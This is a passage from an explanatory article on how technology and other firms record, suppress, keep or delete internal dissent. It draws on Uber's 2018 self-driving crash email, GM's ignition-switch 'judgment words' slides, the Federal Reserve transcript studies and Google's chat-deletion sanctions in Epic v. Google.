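# How Technology Firms Record Internal Dissent, and What the Record Does Later

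## What a record of dissent is

Internal dissent is an objection to a decision, plan or finding, made inside an organisation by someone who works for it or sits on its board. An engineer who tells a manager that a product is not ready to ship is dissenting, and so is a director who votes against an acquisition. Many objections are never recorded. Others end up in an email, a chat thread, a memo or the minutes of a meeting, and a few of those turn up years later in a court case, an accident inquiry or a newspaper, where outsiders read them to work out who knew what, and when.

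Technology firms produce many records of dissent, mostly by accident, because their staff argue in chat channels, email and comments on design documents.

Dissent concerns an organisation's work and the people that work affects, whereas a personal complaint concerns what the organisation has done to the person complaining, such as a pay decision, a bad review or harassment. In practice the two overlap. An employee who objects to a launch and then loses a promotion has a grievance as well as an objection, and the grievance usually depends on showing that the objection came first.

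Whistleblowing means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger through a protected channel, inside or outside the organisation. Dissent does not require suspicion of wrongdoing. Most of it is disagreement over matters of judgement, and the law does not protect an ordinary email to one's boss just because it expresses disagreement. But some US statutes, including the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on corporate fraud, protect an employee who reports certain suspected offences to a supervisor, so a single email can be both dissent and whistleblowing.

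### Why the date matters

A contemporaneous record is a document made at or near the time of the events it describes, before anyone knew the outcome. If an engineer writes a note the morning after a crash about doubts from the week before, the note is close in time, but a careful reader will discount it because the engineer already knew about the crash. An email sent the week before the crash doesn't have this problem.

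Courts and inquiries trust such documents over later testimony because people forget, and because they reshape their memories to fit what happened next. Part of this is hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable after learning that it happened. By the time an investigator interviews a witness, the witness's job, reputation or damages claim may also depend on the answer. The US Federal Rules of Evidence reflect the same preference. Their hearsay exception for business records requires, among other conditions, that someone with knowledge made the record, or supplied its contents, at or near the time of the events it describes.

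People trust a record of dissent because of its date and wording. An old email is strong evidence that its author held a view and told particular people about it, but much weaker evidence that the view was right.

### From objection to evidence

An objection goes through five stages to become evidence. Someone voices it, someone writes it down, someone keeps the document, someone brings the document out, and someone uses it to establish a fact or assign responsibility. The process can stop at any stage, for different reasons at each.

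At the first two stages, dissent goes unrecorded mostly because people stay silent for fear of the consequences, or speak in a meeting where nobody takes notes. Once a document exists, storage settings and company policy determine whether it is kept. When a lawsuit is expected, legal duties to preserve documents also apply. A litigation hold is an instruction to stop deleting documents that may matter to an expected or current lawsuit. For the people and subjects the lawsuit concerns, it overrides routine deletion, such as a chat system that erases messages after a day.

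Internal documents can come out through leaks or government demands, but in American business disputes they come out mainly through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Discovery covers casual messages as well as formal reports, so a remark typed to two colleagues can end up in front of a jury.

Legal privilege lets a company withhold from the other side confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. Copying a lawyer into an email is not enough to make it privileged, but companies and their opponents often fight over which communications qualify.

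If a party to a lawsuit has lost evidence, the court may permit or instruct the jury to assume that the evidence would have hurt that party. This is called an adverse inference. It gives a company a reason to keep even an embarrassing memo, since jurors may imagine something worse than the memo contained. Courts also punish deletion in other ways.

### The Uber email of March 2018

One case covers all five stages. In early 2018 Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, its self-driving car division, was testing modified Volvo SUVs on public roads in Tempe, Arizona. The site had 40 cars and 254 vehicle operators, who sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. Each car originally carried two people, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. In the autumn of 2017 Uber merged the two jobs. The company later told investigators that the change let it increase the number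 of test vehicles and that a new tablet had made logging simple enough for one person, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

Robbie Miller, a manager in the division's testing-operations group, thought the programme was dangerous. On 13 March 2018 he sent an 890-word email to Eric Meyhofer (the head of the division), Jon Thomason (its vice president of software), and five other executives and lawyers. The Information's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster* (2018) gives the recipients and the text. The headline calls Miller a whistleblower, but on the definitions above his email is primarily dissent, though it may also be something else, because he wrote to his own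 executives about how they ran a test programme. MyJoyOnline describes Miller as operations manager for Uber's self-driving trucks. If that is right, he worked slightly outside the car programme he was criticising.

Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of the operator's poor behaviour or the technology. SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018) reports his complaint that the programme had damaged a car on roughly every second day of February, and quotes his view that Uber "shouldn't be hitting things every 15,000 miles". According to Smart Cities Dive, he also reported that operators had to take control every one to three miles, and he listed incidents that nobody had promptly investigated, including one in which a car drove along the sidewalk. He thought some operators lacked proper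 training or vetting and that Uber kept people on after repeated mistakes. Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reports that he proposed putting the second person back in each car.

Miller voiced his objection by writing it to people with the power to change things. Five days later, at 9:58 p.m. on 18 March, one of the Tempe cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. Uber had also designed it not to brake hard when braking could no longer prevent a collision, and had switched off Volvo's emergency braking because its radar and Uber's might interfere with each other. That left the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, who was alone in the car, to prevent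 the crash. The NTSB found that she had been streaming a television show on her phone for the whole trip and looked up about a second before impact.

Miller left Uber that same month. Fortune (2018) reported that The Information published his email on 10 December 2018, after checking its claims with current and former employees. Other outlets called it a leak, so according to public accounts it came out through a reporter rather than legal discovery. Uber replied that the team was focused on "safely and responsibly returning to the road".

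In a lawsuit, Uber could have tried to withhold the email as privileged, because several recipients were lawyers. It would probably have struggled, since nothing in the published accounts reads like a request for legal advice. No judge had to rule on the question because Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash (Fortune, 2019), which prevented the suit most likely to have led to discovery.

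### How the warning compares with the findings

The NTSB adopted its report on 19 November 2019, eleven months after the email became public. The board voted 3-0 (Insurance Journal, 2019) that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her. It found that Uber contributed through inadequate procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of operators, and the lack of an adequate way to deal with automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The board traced all of these to an inadequate safety culture. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not put safety first.

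The board's findings support the main point of Miller's email. He had asked for "a culture rooted in safety" and for a second person in the car, and the board found that removing the second operator had taken away a layer of protection and given the remaining operator more work. The head of operations had also been serving as safety manager, without experience in safety management.

The email's account of how often cars were damaged is harder to reconcile with the investigation's documents. Damage every other day in February would mean about 14 incidents that month. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the documents show 37 earlier crashes and incidents between September 2016 and March 2018, or about two a month. The figures may well measure different things, because the count of 37 covers only cars in autonomous mode,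 while Miller may have included damage that happened while a person was driving.

His complaint that Uber kept bad operators also looks too broad, at least on phone use. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, fired nine and retrained the other nine. The problem was that, as Uber told the NTSB, it made spot-checks infrequently, usually after someone had reported an infraction. Vasquez was not an obviously bad hire either. She had completed the training, and the board ruled out her knowledge of the system as a factor. She had earned a performance bonus for the last quarter of 2017, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, a background document on how Uber ran the programme. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had ever reviewed the footage of her driving.

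The email was a good warning about the programme but only a rough one about the crash on 18 March. Readers who know about the crash may be tempted to treat the email as a forecast. Five days was a short time to reverse a staffing decision across a fleet, but a company can stop testing in an afternoon, and Uber stopped the day after the crash.

The email seems to have played little part in the official inquiry. It does not appear in the operations factual report or its list of attachments, which include Uber's job advertisement, its disciplinary policy and an outside review of its safety culture that Uber commissioned after the crash. It is also absent from the findings and probable cause in the final report. The investigators reached much the same view of the safety culture from interviews, camera footage and company policies.

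Uber later did what Miller had proposed, and more. When it resumed testing on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, every car carried two people. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, a camera system sounded an alert when the person at the wheel looked away for several seconds, and a new safety department was separate from the development teams. Uber also introduced "concern reporting", a formal channel for objections like the one Miller had emailed, through which any employee can raise a safety issue and request a suspension of testing. The NTSB attributes these changes to internal and external reviews after the crash. The email's publication probably had little to do with them, because it came only ten days before testing restarted.

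### Who answered for the death

Only one person was held criminally responsible. Maricopa County prosecutors passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County because they had previously worked with Uber. On 4 March 2019, almost three months after the email became public, the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Polk (2019) cited a thorough review of the evidence presented to her office but gave no reasons and named no documents, so it is unclear whether that evidence included the email. She returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended further work on what the person in the driver's seat could have seen.

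Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* on the Arizona State Law Journal's website. Phoenix New Times' *Was the Backup Driver in an Uber Autonomous Car Crash Wrongfully Charged?* reported her defence team's argument that the grand jury had not heard information critical to the case. Her lawyers also disputed the phone evidence, saying the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another phone. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). At the hearing her lawyer, Albert Jaynes Morrison, asked the court to see Uber as partly to blame for putting her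 in the car without a second employee. Miller had told Uber's executives something similar five years earlier.

A clear written warning can survive, as this email did, and still not decide who is held responsible. The NTSB does not assign fault, and federal law bars any part of its accident reports from evidence in a civil suit for damages. The family settled its claim before the email surfaced. The prosecutors had to decide whether a particular defendant had committed a crime, and proof that executives had received a general warning about the programme would not have settled that for Uber, let alone for the woman at the wheel.

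## Why an objection gets written down or stays unspoken

Robbie Miller put his objection to Uber's test programme in writing, under his own name, and sent it to seven executives and lawyers. Someone who disagrees with a decision at work has easier options, such as grumbling to a friend, raising a mild version in a meeting, or letting it go. The choice depends on how likely they think speaking up is to change the decision, and on how much they expect it to hurt them.

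If an objection is right and the company listens, most of the benefit goes to customers, shareholders or the public. The harm from raising it, which may be no more than a reputation for being difficult, falls on the objector alone and usually comes before any benefit. So a person can care about the outcome, think the objection is probably right, and still have good reason to keep quiet.

An objection sent by email reaches people who weren't in the room and is harder to dismiss than a spoken one, partly because a manager who has received a written warning can't later claim ignorance. Some managers will resent the email for that reason and suspect the author of collecting evidence against them. If the danger never materialises, the email remains as a permanent record of what looks like a false alarm. It protects the author only if the harm occurs, by proving that they gave a warning.

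### What researchers have measured

Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken, management scholars at New York University, described "organizational silence" in a 2000 article that was theoretical and contained no measurements. They argued that silence is collective, and that employees learn from one another that speaking up is dangerous or pointless when managers dislike negative feedback and believe that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy.

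Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin followed this in 2003 with interviews of 40 employees, 85% of whom said that at least once they had felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. Anyone who has worked for a few years can probably remember one such occasion, and 40 people can't give a rate for the whole workforce, so the reasons the employees gave are more informative than the figure. Most often they feared that others would see them in a bad light, for instance as complainers, and that this would damage relationships they valued. Some feared outright punishment, and others thought that speaking would achieve nothing. A policy against retaliation can address a dismissal or a blocked promotion, but it can do little to stop colleagues from thinking less of someone who raises a problem.

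Elad Sherf, Michael Parke and Sofya Isaakyan (2021) pooled earlier studies and found that speaking up and holding back have somewhat different causes. People's belief that they could make a difference was more closely tied to how much they spoke up, while feeling safe was more closely tied to how much they withheld. If that is right, a company that only promises not to punish objectors may reduce silence without hearing many more useful objections, because staff also need to see an objection change something.

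Morrison's 2014 and 2023 reviews of the field show that most of this evidence comes from questionnaires in which employees describe their own behaviour or supervisors rate how much their staff speak up. Supervisors cannot count concerns that nobody raised. The results are mostly correlations. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a formal procedure for dissent, yet surveys of its own staff have found fear of reprisal. Little of the research separates speaking from writing, so it explains why people stay silent better than it explains why people who do speak avoid leaving a record.

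### What gets lost on the way to paper

An objection voiced in a meeting may still go unrecorded, partly because of how minutes are written. *Robert's Rules of Order*, the standard American manual of meeting procedure, advises that minutes record what a meeting did, not what its members said. This keeps minutes short and uncontroversial, but it leaves out the losing side of an argument. Votes can also make members appear to agree more than they do. *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (University of Texas at Austin, 2025) finds that members of the committee that sets US interest rates hold persistently different beliefs about how the economy works, yet the committee often presents a united front, largely because of its chair's power.

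Objections can go unrecorded without anyone wanting to hide them. Summaries remove them more gradually, as each manager condenses a report for someone busier. Managers often cut the doubts first because they take up space and weaken the recommendation. A colleague or lawyer may also advise someone to phone instead of writing. Google's instructions to staff about sensitive subjects in chat are a recent variant of this advice.

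### General Motors and the ignition switch

General Motors (GM) fitted the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of the "run" position, especially if the driver had a heavy key ring. This shut off the engine and disabled the power steering and airbags. Between 2004 and 2006, engineers considered and rejected fixes because they saw the stalls as an inconvenience to customers and found no "acceptable business case" for the changes. GM did not begin its recall until February 2014. The recall eventually covered 2.19 million cars in the United States, and by then GM had identified at least 54 frontal crashes, with more than a dozen deaths, in which the switch may have disabled the airbags.

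GM's board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the ignition switch recall took so long, and his report came out in June 2014. According to the extracts in *GM Ignition Switch Debacle*, a commentary by the safety consultancy Aerossurance, a number of employees told him that they took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any. Valukas found no evidence that anyone had ever issued such an order, and called it an urban myth that employees had passed on over the years. For many meetings he could find no clear record of who attended, what they discussed or what they decided. A myth of this kind is harder to get rid of than a written rule because there is no order to withdraw.

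Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, described another habit to Valukas, the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting nods in agreement with a plan and then leaves with no intention of carrying it out. This is worse for the record than silence, because accurate minutes of such a meeting would show a consensus. Aerossurance points out that others said they knew of the phrase, but that nobody produced evidence of a widespread practice. Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, argued more harshly in Time (2014) that few of GM's staff would risk their careers by reporting problems upward.

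The summaries also left out information. In December 2013, staff presented the case for recalling the cars to the GM committee that decided on recalls, but did not include the information on deaths. Valukas concluded that the committee therefore felt no urgency. GM ordered the first recall about six weeks later, and it was incomplete.

### The words GM told staff to avoid

The most detailed evidence of how GM shaped its written record is a set of training slides from 31 January 2008. They are attached to the *Consent Order* (2014), the settlement in which GM admitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, that it had reported the defect late. GM used the slides to train engineers who worked on interior trim, who were told in a section on documentation to "write smart".

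One slide listed "judgment words" that staff should keep out of reports and presentations. Some were obviously inappropriate, such as "Kevorkianesque", "rolling sarcophagus" and "you're toast", but the list also included "problem", "serious", "dangerous", "failure", "defect", "safety" and "safety related". Another slide supplied replacements. Staff were to write "issue, condition, matter" for "problem" and "has potential safety implications" for "safety", and to say that a defective part "does not perform to design".

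Some of the advice was sound. Staff were told to stick to facts and make sure that any risk they identified was dealt with. The slides contrasted helpful and unhelpful comments from employees who drove company cars. An engineer can do more with a report that the wipers ran for three or four seconds and then quit for several minutes than with "this is a lawsuit waiting to happen". But the unhelpful examples also included a driver's comment that a fault was dangerous and had almost caused an accident. That comment describes the fault's consequences, which somebody deciding on a recall would want to know.

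GM also told staff to ask themselves how they would react if their words appeared in a major newspaper or on television. The slides quoted real internal memos from other carmakers as examples, including one from March 2000 in which a Ford engineer recommended a campaign to fix certain vehicles. An engineer in the audience could reasonably have concluded that recommending a fix in writing was itself risky.

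The words "defect" and "safety" also matter in law. A manufacturer that decides a vehicle has a safety-related defect has five working days to notify the regulator. An engineer who avoids both words makes it harder for a reader to notice that the manufacturer needs to make that decision.

The habit seems to be older than the 2008 session. GM's first draft of a service bulletin about the switch said the cars could "stall", but the version it sent to dealers and the regulator in December 2005 omitted the word, according to CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014). One of the 2008 slides reproduced a headline about recalls in 2003, so GM may have been giving some form of the training for years.

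Valukas put the early failure down mainly to engineers not realising that a stalled car had no airbags. Better vocabulary would not have taught them that, so blaming the word list for the deaths would go too far. Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* (2014) called his report an elaborate whitewash that let GM blame engineers, lawyers and middle managers, and complained that he had interviewed nobody about the 2001 decision to use the weaker of two switch designs. His findings on notes also rest on interviews, and an employee with no notes has a reason to say that the lawyers discouraged them. GM produced the slides six years before the scandal, so they don't have this weakness.

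GM paid a $35 million penalty and agreed to train staff to discuss defects and their consequences openly, and to expressly disavow statements like those on the slides. That commitment outlasts the order's three-year term. Valukas also recommended that employees certify each year that they had reported every safety concern. Aerossurance saw merit in an annual prompt but worried that the certificate could be used against employees in a later inquiry if they had known of something that only looked important after an accident. Requiring the certificate could therefore make the written record more threatening to employees, even though its purpose is to draw out objections.

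### What happened when the Federal Reserve learned of its transcripts

The GM case shows that people who expect hostile readers change what they write, but it offers no comparison with the same people writing freely. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, allows that comparison. From the 1970s, its staff taped meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, to help them write the minutes. Members believed that the staff then erased the tapes. The staff did record over them, but they first typed up a nearly verbatim text and kept a copy without most of the committee knowing.

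Most members of the Federal Reserve's policy committee learned that transcripts of their past meetings existed on a conference call in October 1993, when Henry Gonzalez, a congressman angry about the Fed's secrecy, was pressing it to open up. The Fed quickly agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay. Members could expect the same for future meetings, and the Fed made that formal in February 1995. Alan Greenspan, its chairman, had opposed the idea, telling Congress that members needed to try out half-formed notions and that publication would leave "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

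Researchers call an accident like this a natural experiment, because it comes close to an experiment they would have designed. The transcripts cover the same people, in the same kind of meeting under the same chairman, before and after they learned that outsiders would read their words. It would be hard to make this comparison in a planned study of candour, because participants usually have to know they are being recorded.

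Members nearly always voted with Greenspan, so their votes are a poor measure of disagreement. Ellen Meade, an economist who had worked at the Fed, instead read the transcripts for 1989 to 1997 and noted whether each speaker accepted his proposal, wanted a lower rate or wanted a higher one. The 1,205 preferences she recorded showed far more disagreement than the votes. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) used this data to test a model in which members with careers to protect are more reluctant to dissent in public than in private. It found that members became less likely to voice disagreement with the chairman after 1993.

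Other changes between the two periods weaken that result. The economy moved from recession to steady growth, which may have left less to argue about. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) tried to deal with this in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* by comparing the four years before the discovery with the four years after for the 19 members serving at the time. They used software to sort the language of the transcripts into 40 topics, then trained a statistical model on Meade's readings to find which topics went with disagreement. This let them estimate how likely each member was to go along with Greenspan.

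They also compared newer members with veterans. Newcomers still have more of a reputation to make, so publicity should affect them more, whereas a change in the economy should affect everyone. The table gives the results for the part of the meeting where members debated policy. The last column shows the change for a newcomer relative to a colleague with 20 more years in the Fed system. Both columns are percentages of the average before November 1993.

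| Measure, per member | All members, after 1993 | Newcomers relative to veterans |
|---|---|---|
| Words spoken | +29.9% | +17.3% (not significant) |
| Separate statements | −15.7% | −33.7% |
| Questions asked | −29.4% | −52.1% |
| Numbers cited | +44.6% | +77.8% |
| Estimated chance of not dissenting | −1.3% (not significant) | +3.5% |

Members talked more but in fewer, longer turns, and they asked far fewer questions. Hansen and colleagues read this as a move from conversation to prepared speeches. After 1993 the staff began lightly editing the transcripts, which could account for some of the drop in short remarks, but it would not obviously explain why newcomers' questions fell so much more than veterans'.

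The evidence that members became more conformist is weaker than the usual summary of these studies suggests. Across the whole committee, the estimated chance of dissent did not change significantly. Newcomers became more likely than veterans to go along with Greenspan, but the difference was 3.5%. When the three economists repeated the comparison using Meade's own readings instead of their model's estimates, the difference was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. So the evidence that voiced disagreement fell across the committee is a simple before-and-after comparison, and the result that better controls for other changes over the period is small and concerns newcomers.

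They also found signs of better preparation. In the earlier part of the meeting, where members gave prepared views on the economy, the use of numbers rose by 53.2% overall, and by a further 48.1% for newcomers relative to veterans. Newcomers also covered a wider range of topics there. To check that this was not an existing trend, the economists reran the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990. Almost nothing was significant, which is reassuring. But in a larger sample, newcomers' use of numbers still rose by 38.4% after that date. Although that estimate was too noisy to count as an effect, it is close enough to the real one to make the finding on preparation less secure.

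Finally, they measured influence by how well the topics one member raised predicted what the others, Greenspan in particular, talked about later. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, and the economists concluded that the gain from preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity. This evidence is indirect, since others may take up a member's topics even when the member is wrong, and none of it measures whether the committee set better interest rates.

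Members might also have had their real arguments outside the recorded meetings. In the week before a meeting, Greenspan visited the governors, the members based in Washington, one by one to explain which way he was leaning. When Hansen and colleagues dropped the governors from the sample, the main results became stronger, so these visits probably don't account for the findings. The regional bank presidents who remained in the sample could still have spoken to one another by phone.

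### How far this carries over to engineers

Greenspan and the rest of the committee heard every objection before and after 1993. Publishing the transcripts added only outside readers, five years later. An engineer who enters an objection in a company log immediately gains new readers inside the company, including the manager's manager and perhaps the people who decide promotions. The Fed studies cannot measure the effect of these internal readers, and the interviews on employee silence suggest that employees fear them most. A confidential log could therefore have a stronger chilling effect than the Fed's published transcripts, even though far fewer outsiders would read it.

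The outside readers differ too. After 1993, the Fed's committee members knew that their words would be published and roughly when. A company's log would stay confidential unless it was subpoenaed. The chance of that is small for any single entry, but the reader would be an opposing lawyer looking for the most damaging sentence, and people are bad at weighing a small chance of something that harmful. GM advised staff to picture every document in a newspaper, which pushed them to treat disclosure as certain. That put them in much the same position as the Fed's members, but with a less friendly audience.

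The effect may be larger in companies because jobs there are less secure. A Fed governor's full term is 14 years and a regional bank president's is five, while most American engineers have no fixed term and can lose their jobs at short notice. The "newcomers" whose behaviour changed most at the Fed were already senior people, so a junior researcher with a year in the job would probably be more cautious still. But a test or measurement can settle many engineering disputes, and it is easier to dissent with a result than with a forecast.

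The Fed's transcripts captured whatever anyone said, so researchers could still count the duller speech that caution produced. Because a log holds only what somebody chose to enter, caution would instead lead to missing entries, and a reader could not tell from an empty log whether staff were content or afraid.

Better preparation seems the effect most likely to carry over to companies. Someone who has to write down an objection must work out what is wrong and what evidence would show it, which gives the reader something more useful than a complaint. The drop in questions probably carries over too, and it matters more in engineering, because early doubts about a design often come as questions from people who are not yet sure. The Bank of England has tried to encourage preparation without discouraging questions. After a 2014 review by Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor, it chose not to publish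 transcripts of its committee's early discussions, but agreed to publish, after eight years, transcripts of the meeting at which members explain their votes. A company could likewise let people argue freely in design meetings and ask for written reasons only when somebody makes the decision. The risk is ending up like GM, where investigators could not establish who had attended many of the meetings or what they had decided.

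## How records are kept, deleted and withheld

Many written objections never reach a court, because companies delete messages on a schedule and lawyers withhold some of the rest.

The Justice Department's *Memorandum in Support of the United States' Motion for Sanctions Against Google* (2023) reproduces an exercise Google once used to train staff on how to raise concerns about a product. At 11 p.m., a component of an imaginary product called the gStroller crashes for the 14th time, and a colleague named Echo wants to email the team lead under the heading "This Thing Will Never Work". The trainee can advise Echo to send the email, wait until morning, talk to the lead instead, or move to an "off the record" chat. According to the feedback, the chat was better than the email because Google did not retain such chats, but anyone in the chat could still copy and save the text.

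The exercise was partly about manners, since the feedback's example of the risk was a team lead who takes the chat to the personnel department. But Echo's email also reports 14 failures in one night, and the danger Google pointed out was that somebody might keep a copy.

### When a company has to stop deleting

A retention schedule sets how long a company keeps each type of record. Companies have ordinary reasons to delete old files, which cost money to store, hold personal data that thieves can steal, and cost far more once lawyers have to read them for a lawsuit. American brokerage firms must keep business messages for years, and regulators have fined them more than $2 billion for letting staff use personal messaging apps. No comparable general rule covers chats at technology companies.

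Google kept email for 18 months. It kept chats for between 30 days and 18 months if a user had switched on the "history" setting. With history off, the default in one-to-one chats, messages disappeared after 24 hours, and switching it on mid-conversation saved only later messages. The policy goes back to a 2008 memo in which Kent Walker, now Google's chief legal officer, announced that Google would keep certain chats for less time. The economist Ben Edelman, in *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful*, quotes Walker as asking staff in the memo to "think twice before you write about hot topics".

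A company may lawfully delete records on schedule until a lawsuit is pending or reasonably foreseeable. It then has a duty to preserve evidence, which it normally meets with a litigation hold. Rule 37(e), the federal rule on lost electronic evidence, did not change when this duty begins, according to *Amended Rule 37(e)*, an article in the legal journal Judicature.

A company must preserve relevant records once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, and lawyers often argue over when that was. In the government's case over Google's search business, the Justice Department used Google's own paperwork to set the date. From May 2019, Google had withheld documents from investigators on the ground that it had compiled them in connection with the department's investigation. A company can't easily claim both that it was preparing for a legal fight and that it did not foresee one. The government sued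 in October 2020, so on its account the duty began well over a year before the lawsuit.

People usually object when a decision is new, and lawsuits come years later, so a short retention schedule can lawfully erase an objection long before anyone foresees a case. A legal hold also covers only the people on its list. In a suit over Google's advertising technology, Texas and other states say that 61 of the 202 employees whose files mattered were not under a hold until 2022, although Texas had sent its first formal demand for information in September 2019.

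### What Rule 37(e) requires

Spoliation is the loss or destruction of evidence that a party should have preserved. Since December 2015, a single rule has governed spoliation of electronic evidence in federal courts. The e-Discovery Team blog reproduces the rule's text.

A judge can act under the rule only if the other side shows that the information is gone. The party that lost it must have had a duty to keep it and failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and there must be no way to restore or replace it. If the engineer deleted an email but the manager still has it, the rule does not apply. Email often survives this way because each recipient has a copy. A chat system that erases a conversation for everyone at once leaves no such copies.

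The committee that drafted the rule wrote in its notes that the "reasonable steps" standard does not call for perfection, and that courts should consider a party's resources and sophistication. A small firm that loses a laptop in a flood may have done enough, but a large software company would find it harder to explain leaving automatic deletion running on its own product.

If the loss harmed the other side's case, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary" to cure the harm, such as letting lawyers tell the jury about the missing evidence. The judge may impose severe measures only if the party acted with intent to deprive its opponent of the information. These are presuming that the evidence was unfavourable, instructing the jury that it may or must presume so, and ending the case against that party.

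An adverse inference requires intent because someone who destroys a document to keep it out of court probably thinks it is damaging, so a jury can reasonably guess at its contents. Losing a document through carelessness reveals nothing about what was in it. Before 2015 some federal courts allowed the inference for negligence anyway, which gave companies a reason to keep everything. Allman (2024) describes the present rule as one uniform standard, with severe measures available only for "specific intent". The judge does not have to impose them even when intent is proven, because the remedy must still fit the loss.

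An opponent may struggle to prove intent when the best evidence was in deleted messages. Google's opponents overcame this problem because staff sometimes discussed the deletion in chats that Google had kept.

### The Google Chat findings

Epic Games, which makes Fortnite, sued Google in August 2020 over its control of app sales on Android phones. Google put about 360 people under a litigation hold, which saved their email automatically. But it left each of them to decide whether a chat was relevant and, if so, to turn on chat history to save it. That October, Google told the judge, James Donato of the federal court in San Francisco, that it had taken all appropriate steps to preserve evidence.

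Donato held hearings in January 2023 and issued his findings in March. Edelman quotes them at length in *Google Discovery Violations in Epic Games v. Google*. Google could have turned chat history on for everyone under the hold but chose not to, and never checked whether employees were saving relevant chats. When one employee recognised that a conversation fell under a hold, the other offered to remove him from it. Another employee noted being on legal hold but still preferred to keep history off. Donato also found that Google was "not truthful" in claiming that it could not change the default for individual employees. He concluded that Google had not taken reasonable steps to preserve the chats and had intended to keep them out of the litigation.

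The judge ordered Google to pay what the plaintiffs had spent on raising the matter, but he put off the main penalty until they had gathered the rest of their evidence and could better estimate what was missing. Before the trial he settled on a permissive adverse inference, which allowed jurors to assume that the missing evidence would have hurt Google but did not require them to.

The trial produced worse evidence. Margaret Lam, who worked on Google's revenue-sharing contracts with phone makers, testified that it had been up to her which chats to preserve and that she had "no idea" what was relevant. In another exchange, an executive asked in writing whether Google had divided its restrictions on phone makers between two sets of contracts because of "anticompetitive concerns". A colleague replied, "This might be better discussed in person as opposed to writing." The question wasn't quite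 an objection, but objections start with questions like it, and the reply was meant to end the written discussion.

Donato called this "the most serious and disturbing evidence I have ever seen" of a party suppressing evidence. He questioned Walker in a separate hearing and found that Walker had not investigated the problem. He considered ordering the jury to draw the inference, but left it optional. In the Northern District of California's *Order re Google's Renewed Motion for Judgment as Matter of Law* (2024), he wrote that he could have made the instruction mandatory but took "the conservative approach".

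In December 2023 the jury found unanimously for Epic. Jurors don't give reasons, so nobody can tell how much the inference influenced them, and they had plenty of other evidence, including the contracts. On 31 July 2025 a three-judge panel of a federal appeals court upheld the verdict in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC* (McKeown, 2025). The summary of the panel's rulings at the front of the opinion covers the market definition, the use of a jury and the court order against Google, but not the missing chats.

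### Google's defence

Google argued that its steps were reasonable and that the plaintiffs could not show any harm. It said they already had a huge body of contracts, emails and strategy papers, and that nothing suggested the chats contained anything different. It pointed out that most of the conduct they complained of came before Epic sued, when Google could delete chats freely. It also argued that chats about motives mattered little because antitrust law is concerned with the effects of a company's conduct.

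In the search case, Google also argued that staff were less likely to discuss anything substantive with history off, and that the government had enough information to complain years earlier, from correspondence in other investigations, a 2021 filing in the Epic case and Google's public help pages. The Justice Department's *The United States' Reply in Support of Its Motion for Sanctions* (2023) disputes both arguments. The government replied that Google had told it in November 2019 that the hold "suspends auto-deletion". Google went on deleting history-off chats until February 2023.

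Google's best point is about timing. Some of the most quoted messages predate the lawsuit, and Donato told Epic not to argue to the jury about conduct before August 2020. Google's claim about substance is much weaker, since Lam wrote that she discussed the revenue-sharing contracts "all day" and did not have history on for all her chats.

Letting employees choose whether to keep their messages seems to have failed almost completely. An expert for the states in the Texas case studied a log of 21,269 messages and found that at least 18,566 of them, or 87%, were gone. No employee in the log had personally switched history on. The expert was working for Google's opponents and the log covers a limited period, but a preservation policy that nobody in the log followed is hard to defend, even if the figure for the whole company was much better.

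### Two judges who imposed no penalty

Amit Mehta, the judge in the search case, and Leonie Brinkema, who heard the government's separate advertising technology case, considered the same practice. Each ruled without a jury that Google had broken antitrust law, but neither punished it for the chats.

BakerHostetler's *Antitrust Sanctions* (2024), a law firm's note on Mehta's decision of August 2024, reports that the decision runs to 286 pages and deals with sanctions in three pages at the end. Mehta wrote that he was "taken aback" by how far Google went to avoid leaving a paper trail. He also thought the effort had worked. The case lacked the openly anticompetitive messages that featured in the government's earlier case against Microsoft, and he wrote that Google had trained staff "rather effectively, not to create 'bad' evidence".

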